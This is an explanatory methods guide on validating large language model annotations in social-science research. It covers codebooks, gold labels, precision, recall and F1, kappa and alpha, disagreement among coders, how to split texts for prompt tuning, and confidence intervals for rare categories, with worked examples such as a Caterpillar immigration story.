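# Validating large language models as text annotators in social-science research

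## What validating a language model's annotations involves

Text annotation means assigning labels to texts, or recording information found in them, according to written rules called a codebook. Social scientists use it to turn newspaper articles, speeches and social media posts into data they can count. People did this by hand for most of the field's history, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. A model can label fifty thousand articles cheaply, but some of the labels will be wrong, and the output doesn't show which ones. Validation means finding out how many labels are wrong, what kinds of mistakes they are, and whether the errors are acceptable for the study.

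### One article, start to finish

In May 2013, Gwenne Henricks, chief technology officer of the machinery maker Caterpillar, urged Congress to pass immigration reform because the company needed more skilled scientists and engineers. Suppose a collection includes a news story about this, and the codebook question is whether a company takes a public position on immigration.

Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, asked OpenAI models questions of this kind about 836 large American companies and nine political issues. They searched a news archive for agency stories and press releases that mentioned both a company and a keyword such as "immigration reform", then merged repeated coverage of the same event, which left 51,978 stories. They used a script to send each story to the model with a prompt. In the prompt, they asked whether the company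 or its chief executive had publicly supported or opposed the issue, in words or in actions, and told the model to answer yes or no "without further comments". For the Caterpillar story, the blanks in the prompt would hold the company's name and "Immigration (including Border Security)".

The model replies with one word, "Yes", and a few lines of code parse the reply, recording it as a 1 in the right column. Later prompts filled in more columns. The reply to one contained six answers separated by vertical bars, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The reply to another was a short record in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a sentence or two of reasoning and a category number. In the finished dataset, the story is one row: Caterpillar, May 2013, immigration, liberal, justified by business interests.

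Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. The prompt mentions the company and its chief executive, but Henricks was the chief technology officer. The codebook should specify whether a chief technology officer speaks for the company, so that neither human coders nor the model have to guess. Conway and colleagues examined relevant stories that the model had rejected and traced most of the misses to misunderstood topics, so they spelled the topics out in the prompt, which is why it contains "including Border Security". Parsing the replies can also introduce errors. Models sometimes add a sentence despite the instruction, or refuse to answer, and a script that searches for the letters "yes" anywhere in the reply will also match "yesterday".

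A good codebook entry names a category and shows what belongs in it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal that names the Friday tutorial and says the student will read the materials scores 1. A goal scores 2 only if it also says how many articles the student will read and where the teacher assigned them.

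### Classification and extraction

The immigration question is a classification task because the researcher fixes the possible answers before the model reads anything. In entity extraction, the researcher asks which people, organisations, places or events a text mentions, often with details such as role or employer. For the Caterpillar story, a correct answer would include Gwenne Henricks (person, chief technology officer, Caterpillar), Caterpillar itself, and Congress. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds career records of politicians, also distinguishes classification, where the model picks from a finite set of labels, from extraction, where researchers know what kind of fact they want but cannot list the answers in advance.

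Extraction needs a codebook too. Under the instruction in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), named animals and fictional characters count as persons, and "abstract or metaphorical places" count as locations. Somebody mapping who holds power in a country would want narrower definitions. Anyone scoring the output also needs a rule for when two spellings count as the same answer. In *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline*, Solovev and Lasser (2026) extracted ties among politicians and officials from 300,000 Austrian and 500,000 Polish articles. They point out that "Tusk", "Donald Tusk" and the Polish genitive "Tuska" can become three separate people unless a further step links them.

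Many projects do the two tasks in sequence, for instance by extracting the relevant passage and then classifying it. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that any instability in either step carries over into the final result.

### Scoring against gold labels

To score a model, researchers have people label a subset of the texts under the same codebook, then compare the model's labels with theirs. These human labels are usually called gold labels and are treated as correct for the comparison, although careful people also disagree about labels. Fang and colleagues advise keeping this subset strictly separate from any examples in the prompt, and deciding before annotation starts what level of agreement would be good enough for the study.

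Here is an invented result for the immigration question on 1,000 hand-labelled articles.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label yes | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Gold label no | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a real corporate position that the model missed. A false positive is an article that the model wrongly marked as containing one. The true positives and true negatives are the cases where model and gold label agree. Three measures follow from the table:

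Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 80 / 120 = 0.67

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 80 / 100 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Two thirds of the articles the model marked contain a position (precision), and it found four fifths of the articles that contain one (recall). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that answered yes for every article would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

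Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 94% in this table, but a model that answered no to everything would reach 90%. In the study by Conway and colleagues, two of the researchers separately labelled 545 articles about Disney, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson, and after discussion agreed that 45 described a company taking a stance on one of the nine issues. With the prompt they chose, the model found 41 of the 45 and raised 54 false alarms, for a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.43. Its accuracy was 89%, lower than the 92% it would have reached by answering no for every article.

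A longer, three-part prompt had a much higher F1 score (0.73 against 0.59), but they rejected it because it missed 10 of the 45 relevant stories. A later prompt could remove false positives, but no later step could recover a story that the first prompt had dropped. That seems the right choice for a first filter, because F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, and here missed stories mattered more.

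However, those scores come from a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI later retired. The full run in August 2025 used its successor, which marked 119 of the test articles, compared with 95 for the old version. The recall of 0.91 was therefore not measured on the model that labeled the dataset. Because the successor marked more articles, its recall is probably no lower, but its precision may well be lower.

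For extraction, precision, recall and F1 work the same way, but they are calculated over names or facts instead of articles. Accuracy cannot be calculated because it requires the number of true negatives, and nobody can count the names that an article doesn't mention.

### Stable and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent annotation gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a label measures the concept it is meant to measure. Annotations can easily be reliable without being valid. In one invented news story, a senator gives a speech about border security at a Caterpillar plant, and the company takes no position. A model labeling whether the company took a position might answer yes because the story contains the company, the topic and some strong opinions. If it answers yes in all ten runs of the same prompt, its labels are perfectly reliable but wrong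 every time.

A keyword search is perfectly repeatable, since it always returns the same articles from the same archive. But of the 51,978 stories that Conway and colleagues gathered by keyword, only 9,917, about a fifth, were kept as actual stances. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue more generally in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that mechanical rules such as counting a keyword are trivial to replicate but typically fail to capture the concept.

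*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) measures the same gap for GPT-3.5, an older language model. Averaged over all tasks, two runs gave a text the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. On the simplest task, deciding whether a text was relevant, the model matched trained human annotators between 59% and 83% of the time, depending on the collection. The 59% came from tweets posted in January 2023, where the model kept misclassifying tweets about the suspension of particular users. The prompt had no example of such a tweet. Rerunning the model would have done little to expose the problem.

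Agreement between a model and people is better evidence, but it can mislead for the same reason. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-date transcripts for romantic attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pairs had actually exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the raters treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. This is a single study, and it concerns predicting an outcome rather than applying a codebook. Still, gold labels cannot reveal a model's misreading if the people who made them share it.

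### From hand coding to prompting

Researchers were checking labels long before language models existed. Systematic content analysis developed alongside mass newspapers in the early twentieth century, and its practitioners tested reliability by having several people code the same texts. Researchers later used computers to apply dictionaries, which count words from a fixed list, and then trained classifiers, which learn a category from hand-labelled examples. Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, welcomed the savings from such methods but warned that they were "no substitute for careful thought". Researchers judged these methods mainly by their agreement with human coders and blamed the algorithm for disagreements.

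Training a classifier requires hand-coded texts, so researchers who used one could not skip the hand coding. A language model can label texts from a prompt alone, which means a hurried researcher can now leave out the hand-coded sample needed for validation.

Gilardi and colleagues popularized prompting with a study of 6,183 tweets and news articles, in which ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, who are paid per task on an online platform. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. People who cite the study often omit two details. Accuracy was measured only on texts on which both trained annotators had agreed, which removes the hardest cases. The human annotation of stance, topic and policy frames also failed for the news articles, so the finding is based mostly on tweets.

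The ranking has still held up. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers apply identical codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. After correcting for chance, all but the oldest model agreed with the students about as closely as the students agreed with one another, and the crowd workers agreed with the students less. But beating crowd workers is a low bar, and a good average over 14 studies does not show that a model will do well on a new one. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) similarly argue that social scientists still need to validate their own measure when a model scores well on public benchmarks. Yet a large fraction of the 93 papers covered by the literature review in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) recommend annotating with language models without rigorous validation.

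### What published studies do

The best evidence on current practice comes from *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026). Desai, Card and Jacobs collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals, narrowed them to 246 by keyword, and screened those by hand for studies in which researchers prompted a language model to produce a category or a number for a social concept. Only 27 qualified, none from 2022 and none from the three sociology journals. These papers contain 50 measurement tasks, of which 47 are annotation and three are simulations of survey respondents. The survey excludes entity extraction in the usual sense because the output had to be a category or a number.

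The papers report no validation for 8 of the 50 tasks, though the researchers may have checked without saying so. Annotations from 5 of those 8 tasks were used in a paper's main analysis. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 received only one kind of check. The most common kind by far was a comparison with a reference measure of the same concept. Other checks for the immigration question could test whether corporate positions become more frequent when Congress debates the issue, as theory would suggest, or whether the model mistakes articles about a company's visa paperwork for a political stance.

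A comparison with a large random sample that careful people have labelled is better evidence than several weak tests together, so one kind of check can be enough. The problem is the quality of the reference labels. For 6 tasks, the papers do not report how well the human annotators agreed with one another. For 8 tasks, the researchers took their reference labels from an off-the-shelf program such as LIWC, a word-counting dictionary, and in 6 of those they did not check whether the program worked on their texts.

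The earlier steps are often just as hard to inspect. In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it for the model. Only 6 tasks have an explanation of how the researchers turned the model's replies into labels. One team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another kept resending the prompt until the model returned a number. Either choice could bias the results if the texts that caused these problems differ from the rest.

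The size of the reference sample also matters. In one case, it held 50 of 68,000 posts. If a category makes up 2% of a collection, a random sample of 50 contains one example of it on average, and recall computed from one example can only be 0 or 1.

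## Gold labels and disagreement among human coders

A larger reference sample helps only if its labels are good, and human coders disagree with one another. How a team combines several coders' judgments into one gold label per text determines what the team can conclude when a model's label differs.

### How a team makes gold labels

Coders usually train by reading the codebook, labeling the same few dozen texts and comparing answers. The team rewrites any rule that coders interpreted differently. Each coder then labels a new set of texts alone. The team calculates how often these labels agree and then settles the disagreements, a step called adjudication. The coders may discuss each case, a senior researcher may decide, or the team may use the majority label. Coders agree almost perfectly after discussion because its purpose is to resolve their differences. Only the labels from before the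 discussion show whether different people can apply the codebook in the same way.

Suppose two coders disagree about whether Caterpillar's chief technology officer speaks for the company, and after discussion they settle on yes. If they also add a sentence about other executives to the codebook, the next coder and the model can follow it. Otherwise, only those two coders know the rule, and the model will look wrong on every story of this kind.

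This seems to happen a lot. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for sorting politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.)

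Some researchers now let models make the reference labels. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic social media posts about academic research. Haman kept a label only when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it, and then checked the labels himself. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of these labels. As Haman acknowledges, those figures apply to posts that are easy by design, because he excluded any post on which the three models disagreed. He also cites experiments in which seeing a model's suggestions first changed annotators' labels, which can inflate the model's score when researchers use those labels to evaluate it. Coders should therefore not see the model's answer before they give their own.

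### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of texts that two coders label the same way. With three or more coders, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It can be misleading because two coders who both answer no almost every time will agree on most texts, even if they understood none of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

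kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes/no question, chance agreement is the product of the two coders' shares of yes, plus the product of their shares of no. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same text that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone pooled all the labels and drew pairs at random. For two coders and a yes/no question, the formula in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, comes down to:

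alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (number of yes labels × number of no labels)

The total number of labels, n, is twice the number of texts, and d is the number of texts on which the coders differ. Suppose two coders answer the immigration question for 100 articles.

| | Coder B yes | Coder B no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A yes | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Coder A no | 5 | 86 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

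Percent agreement = (4 + 86) / 100 = 0.90

Chance agreement = 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836

kappa = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

alpha = 1 − (199 × 10) / (18 × 182) = 0.39

The two coders agreed on 90 of the 100 articles, but neither coder thought that 86 of those 90 were relevant. At least one coder saw a corporate position in 14 articles, and both saw one in only 4. If the category were common, with 45 articles that both marked yes and 45 that both marked no, the same ten disagreements would give an alpha of 0.80.

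Nakamura and colleagues had three people judge whether passages from interviews with retired American diplomats discuss commercial issues. Pairwise agreement was 0.900, but alpha was 0.372. With three coders, that agreement rate means they split on 15 of the 100 passages, and the alpha implies that only about 9% of all labels were yes. On another of their tasks, judging whether texts about guns discuss gun regulation, the coders agreed less often (0.72) but had a higher alpha (0.41).

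For a study that counts a rare category, the low alpha is a fair warning that the coders couldn't agree on which texts belong in it, although some statisticians regard this behaviour as a defect of the measure. The more serious problem is that alpha is unstable when few texts are positive. If coder B changes one answer from no to yes on an article that coder A had marked yes, alpha in the example rises from 0.39 to 0.48. It makes sense to report percent agreement, alpha and the number of positive texts together.

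Kappa and alpha are usually close for two coders, but kappa is slightly higher when the coders use a category at different rates, even if they agree equally often. If two coders each mark 9 of 100 articles and agree on 90 of the 100, both measures are 0.39. If one coder marks 14 articles and the other marks only 4 of those 14, they still agree on 90 and alpha is still 0.39, but kappa rises to 0.41. Alpha also handles any number of coders, missing labels and ordered scales. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders rate 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave some blank. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced, because near misses then count as smaller disagreements. In content analysis, the usual standard is an alpha of at least 0.80, with 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative conclusions.

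### What a mismatch with a gold label proves

Researchers normally count every difference between the model's label and the gold label as a model error. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Under the codebook, each text has exactly one correct label.
2. The gold label is that correct label.
3. The model gave a different label.
4. Therefore, the model is wrong.

A model's label is wrong if it differs from the human's, the text has only one correct label, and the human chose it. Anyone can check the first condition by comparing the labels, but the other two are assumptions. The human may have chosen the wrong label and the model the right one, or the text may allow both readings, in which case neither has made an error.

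Sometimes both assumptions clearly hold. For example, if the company takes no position in a story and the model answers yes because a senator spoke at the company's plant, the model is wrong.

Human errors are also easy to find. A well-known dataset of political violence in Pakistan, which coders built from newspaper reports, contains several nearly identical accounts of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. The coders labeled some as government attacks on civilians and others as attacks on armed groups. No model can match both labels except by luck. Such errors limit how well any model can score. A flawless model will get 90% accuracy against gold labels that are wrong on 10% of texts, and the effect is worse for rare categories. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles contain a corporate position, and the coders find all of them but also wrongly mark 18 others.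 The flawless model's recall is then 100/118, or 0.85.

Some texts can reasonably be coded either way. One task in Nakamura and colleagues' study asks whether a text is about the enforcement of smoking bans. Under its codebook, penalties count, but a mention of rules is borderline unless penalties are central. In one newspaper paragraph from this task, council members in Snellville, Georgia, debate how strict a proposed ban should be, and the paragraph then lists fines of $50 to $250 for people who break it. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether penalties are central here, and the three coders' alpha on this task was only 0.22.

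Somebody has to reread the texts to tell whether a disagreement comes from the model, the gold labels or the written rule. In Tai and Li's procedure, a reviewer looks at the text, the rule, the gold label and the model's label. If the rule clearly supports the gold label, the model is wrong. If the rule supports the model's label, the gold label is wrong, and if similar texts have different gold labels, the gold labels are inconsistent. If the rule is incomplete or contradictory, the reviewer can repair it, unless the repair requires a new decision about the concept, which the researcher has to make.

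The summit codebook had a contradiction. One clarification classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as plain description, while another passage allowed credit for future actions. A statement crediting the EU with something it should do next fitted both rules. Tai and Li rewrote the clarification and tested it on 321 statements that they had not used to find the problem. With Llama 3.3, F1 for credit-sharing rose from 0.59 to 0.65, while F1 for plain description fell from 0.62 to 0.61. They caution that a higher score shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better, and the new rule could still be a worse definition of the concept.

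In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators separate labeling errors from legitimate disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators wrote a reason for each label, then judged in a second round whether the reasons were valid. A label without a valid reason counts as an error. When two labels for the same item both have valid reasons, the item allows both. This takes more work than a majority vote, which can't distinguish errors from legitimate disagreement.

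### Fourteen studies, recoded

The best evidence on how often ambiguity is to blame comes from Nakamura and colleagues. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth, on whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat, because they expected that concept to be hard for models. From each study, they chose one yes/no concept and drew 100 texts at random. Most of the studies had not published a codebook, so they had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the articles and checked the results themselves. They asked for definitions and classification rules of no more than ten words each.

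The three doctoral students then labelled all 1,400 texts separately, without discussing difficult cases. The 13 models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), received the same instructions. The coders' alpha ranged from 0.87 for attacks on opponents in campaign messages to −0.02 for emotive language in parliamentary speeches, which is no better than chance. Only 3 of the 14 tasks reached 0.667. Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven below it.

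| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between coders and each model except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Share of labels on which model and coder agree, when the other two coders agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The same share, when the other two coders differ | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models on texts where the coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
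| Disagreement among models on texts that split the coders | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 2 of the 13 models dissent, it is 0.26, so on an average text that divided the coders, roughly two models disagreed with the others. On texts where the coders were unanimous, the models mostly were too.

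In these tasks, models' disagreements closely track those among human coders, so a good part of what a validation study would record as model error probably comes from unclear texts or rules rather than from problems specific to the models.

The three coders agreed on most texts, and the models mislabeled some of those too. In the more reliable tasks, the coders were unanimous on 565 of the 700 texts. Based on the averages in the table, the average model contradicted all three coders on about 37 of these (7%) and sided with the lone dissenter on about 46 of the other 135. More than two in five of its mismatches with the majority label were therefore on unanimous texts. In the less reliable tasks, the share was about a third. These figures are rough, and the average includes some small, older models. Still, when three people who have not conferred give the same label and the model gives another,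 model error is the most likely explanation.

If vague rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on memos and meeting records from Cold War crises, which coders classified by whether they focused on the adversary's politics or on military matters. A new codebook had fuller definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders, but two of the smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

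Part of the coders' gain may come from practice, since they had already labelled the same 100 texts and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers offer a cleaner comparison because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or the new codebook for 20 of the texts. On the same scale from 0 to 0.5, disagreement among the workers was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the three coders was only slightly higher with the new codebook, at 66% compared with 60%, and the difference could be due to chance. The clearer rules made the workers more consistent with one another, but it is less certain that the rules brought them closer to the coders' reading.

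### Were the human coders good enough?

Nakamura and colleagues served as the three coders themselves, and presumably specialised in few of the 14 topics. They had no training or pilot round and did not reconcile their labels. A weak human benchmark is easy for a model to match, and they concede that theirs "likely understates what a trained coding team would achieve".

The authors skipped these steps on purpose. Coders who settle a difficult case in conversation gain information that the model never receives, so the comparison is no longer between annotators with the same instructions. They also checked whether their own coding was unusual. In three of the studies, the original annotators had coded the same concept, and the authors disagreed with them no more than with one another. The authors then recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for the climate speeches and three for a task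 on World Bank loan conditions, and each labelled 20 texts from their own field. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed and 60% of the time on texts that divided the models, the same rates as the authors.

The last check replaced the short codebooks with detailed ones from three other projects. On sentences from British party manifestos, the authors' alpha was 0.51, against 0.45 among the six original expert coders. On nostalgia in European manifestos, it was 0.55 against 0.56. On the Pakistan dataset, which has 12 categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels (0.64 and 0.67) more than the authors did (0.46). This result may overstate the models' ability, since the dataset has long been public and could have been in their training data.

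This is a good reply to the charge that the authors were careless or eccentric coders, but it doesn't show how models compare with a trained team, and the study doesn't claim to. The gap between 0.78 and 0.43 for the summit codebook suggests that training can greatly increase agreement. It is less clear what the coders learn from it. If they learned to recognise the concept better, their labels are a better standard than any in the 14-study replication. If they mostly learned one another's habits, the higher alpha reflects greater reliability without added validity. To find out, researchers could write down everything the coders settled in training and give the longer codebook to new coders. If agreement stays near 0.43, the written rules still don't contain whatever the first team learned.

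Teams usually adjudicate disagreements between coders, so a model is rarely compared with a single coder's labels. When Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the coders' majority label instead of with individual coders, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. The models' majority label also agreed with individual coders better than single models did, by 0.07. Voting removes individual slips but also minority readings that may be just as defensible, so the original labels are worth keeping alongside the adjudicated ones. The original labels show which texts were hard, as do disagreements among models and, for some models, changes between repeated runs. For texts that stay ambiguous under a good codebook, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of a single estimate.

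### Checking labels without human coders

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, distrusts human labels because coders tire, their standards drift, and crowd workers may hand the task to a chatbot. By one estimate she cites, 33% to 46% of crowd workers do so. As an alternative, she proposes testing whether a model can reconstruct a passage from its label. The idea comes from regression, where researchers check an estimate by seeing how well the fitted values match the data.

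Suppose the model labels a financial news headline as negative. The test then runs as follows:

1. The model writes 100 new passages that are negative, with a similar subject, style and length.
2. A second model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between the original's vector and those of the new passages.
3. To find out what score to expect from a correct label, the model writes further negative passages, and each gets a score in the same way.
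4. If the original's score falls in the lowest 5% of this distribution, the test rejects the label.

The test is inconclusive unless two other conditions hold. The model must label at least 90% of its own negative passages as negative, a check Hansen calls annotation backtranslation. Passages written for different labels must also differ enough from one another, which she calls separation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a *Wall Street Journal* headline about a bad end to the year for crypto investors "negative". The label passed because its score of 0.605 was above the threshold of 0.591. On a five-point scale, the model chose "mostly negative", but it gave that label to only 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative. This check required no human coder. A category that a model can't recognise in its own writing is probably too fine or too vague to use.

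Hansen then compared the method with human labels on sentences from financial news, which five to eight people had each marked as positive, neutral or negative for an investor. She drew 100 sentences on which all the annotators agreed and 100 on which only 50% to 66% did. After she removed sentences without a verdict, 84 remained in the first group and 82 in the second. The test accepted 82% of the model's labels in the first group and 68% in the second, while the model's labels matched the human labels for 92% and 65% of the sentences.

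The model and the human annotators disagreed on 36 sentences. The human label was neutral for all 36, and the model chose positive for 31 of them. The test accepted 21 of the 36 model labels. One of the sentences reports restructuring costs of about 30 million euros. Every human annotator marked it neutral, while the model marked it negative. Hansen argues that the model picked up economic meaning that people missed, and her argument is reasonable for this sentence.

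However, the result is weak general evidence that the model was right. With the two groups pooled, the test accepted 62% of the model's positive labels when people also said positive and 52% when people said neutral. These rates are too close for the test to do much to settle whether the model or the people were right. The test also rejected 8 of the 24 positive labels on which the model and all the annotators agreed.

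Hansen discusses one error that the test would miss. If a model consistently swaps positive and negative, both when it reads and when it writes, the two mistakes cancel out and every label passes. She considers this highly unlikely, and a complete swap probably is, but a milder version seems much more plausible. A model that treats any company expansion as good news for shareholders will label expansion stories as positive and also write them when asked for positive news. Those labels will pass even if the researcher's codebook would call routine expansion neutral.

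The separation condition should limit such problems, but it appears very easy to pass. As Hansen describes it, the threshold comes from repeating the same comparison that produces the score, so the score will rarely exceed it. Every separation test she reports with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes. In one, passages written as "mostly negative" were closer to the "negative" passages (0.639) than the original text was (0.620), and they still counted as distinct.

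The method also works better for labels that describe a whole passage, such as its tone, than for labels that depend on a small part of it. In a long article about quarterly earnings, one sentence in which the chief executive backs immigration reform would make "yes" the correct answer to the corporate position question, but passages written from that label would look nothing like the article. Hansen notes that the test rejects labels for aspects that matter little to a text's character. Many of the facts that social scientists look for in news articles are minor aspects of this kind.

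## Choosing and sizing the hand-checked sample

Researchers have to hand-code some of the texts because no automatic check replaces human labels for facts that are hard to find in a long article. They need to decide which texts to code, how many, and whether the coders may see the model's answers. A poor choice on any of these can make a mediocre model look good.

### Tuning texts and held-out texts

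First prompts are rarely good. Fang and colleagues got an alpha of only 0.22 against the gold labels on ten conversations with their first prompt for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. The model scored seven of the ten too high. It explained one of these scores by describing the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it was also counting qualities that the researchers treat as separate from specificity. After several rounds of revision, alpha reached 0.89.

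When researchers revise a prompt by studying its errors on certain texts, its score on those texts rises partly because the instructions get clearer and partly because they come to fit the oddities of those texts. Only the first improvement carries over to other texts. To keep the second out of the reported score, researchers split the gold labels into a tuning set and a held-out set. They can read the errors on the tuning set and revise the prompt as often as they like, then score the final prompt once on the held-out set and report that score.

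Picking the best of several prompts inflates its score, even if nobody reads the errors. This effect is called the winner's curse. Suppose 16 prompts would each label 80% of texts correctly in the long run, and a researcher tests each one on 100 texts. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winning prompt will score about 87% in the test but about 80% on new texts. With four prompts, the inflation is about 4 points. In practice, the inflation is smaller because prompts tested on the same texts tend to share errors.

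Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much higher an instruction scores on the items used to select it than on new items. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks that included sorting questions and bank customers' messages into categories. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. When the fixed set had 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some of these searches ran for 20 rounds, so someone who compares five prompts by hand would probably see a smaller gap.

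A held-out set stops being held out once it affects the choice of prompt. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), an automatic optimizer searched for prompts that detect toxic comments, and the researchers then used 1,000 test texts to score the candidates it had rejected. The best rejected prompt looked 0.021 more accurate than the one the optimizer had returned. After they corrected for having used the test data to pick that prompt, the difference was −0.001, so switching to it would have raised the reported score without improving accuracy.

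Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the gold labels into three parts: 10% to 20% for free experimentation, 40% to 60% for comparing a fixed list of prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score. A team that compares only two or three prompts can probably merge the first two parts. Tai and Li also fixed the list, wording and order of their codebook revisions before testing them on fresh statements.

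News collections need one more precaution because many newspapers print the same agency story. If one copy is in the tuning set and another in the held-out set, the held-out copy isn't a new text. Researchers can keep all copies of a story on the same side of the split, as *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) does with related examples in its study of psychological risks in chatbot conversations.

### How many texts

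A score from a sample comes with a margin of error. For a share p measured on n random texts, the textbook 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 90% on 200 texts has a margin of about 4 points. Turned around, the formula gives the number of texts for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of the English verb "consider", aims for a margin of error of 1 percentage point, which takes 1,475 texts at an accuracy of 96%, or somewhat fewer if the collection is small. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, consider 100 to 200 documents typically enough. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test that needs 50 to 100 examples and at least three annotators to determine whether a model can stand in for a human annotator.

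All of these numbers can be far too small for a rare category, because the n that matters for recall is the number of relevant texts. If prevalence is 2%, 500 random texts contain about 10 relevant ones, and an unlucky draw might contain 4. Suppose there are 10 and the model finds 8. Recall is 80%, and the textbook formula gives an interval from 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better in small samples:

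(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 8 out of 10, it runs from 49% to 94%. The model may be missing half of the relevant articles or almost none.

| Random texts coded | Relevant texts at 2% prevalence | Found by the model | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

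Prevalence also changes precision, even when the model's error rates stay the same. A model that finds 80% of relevant texts and wrongly marks 5% of irrelevant ones has a precision of 94% if half the texts are relevant, 64% if 10% are, and 25% if 2% are. Precision falls because the 5% error rate applies to more irrelevant texts while there are fewer relevant ones to find. Precision measured on a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to precision in a collection where the category is rare.

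### Oversampling the rare category

Few teams can hand-code 5,000 texts. Stratified sampling yields more relevant texts for the same amount of hand-coding. Researchers divide the collection into groups, called strata, by something they know about every text in advance, such as whether it contains a keyword. They then draw at random within each group, at a higher rate where they expect the rare category to be more common.

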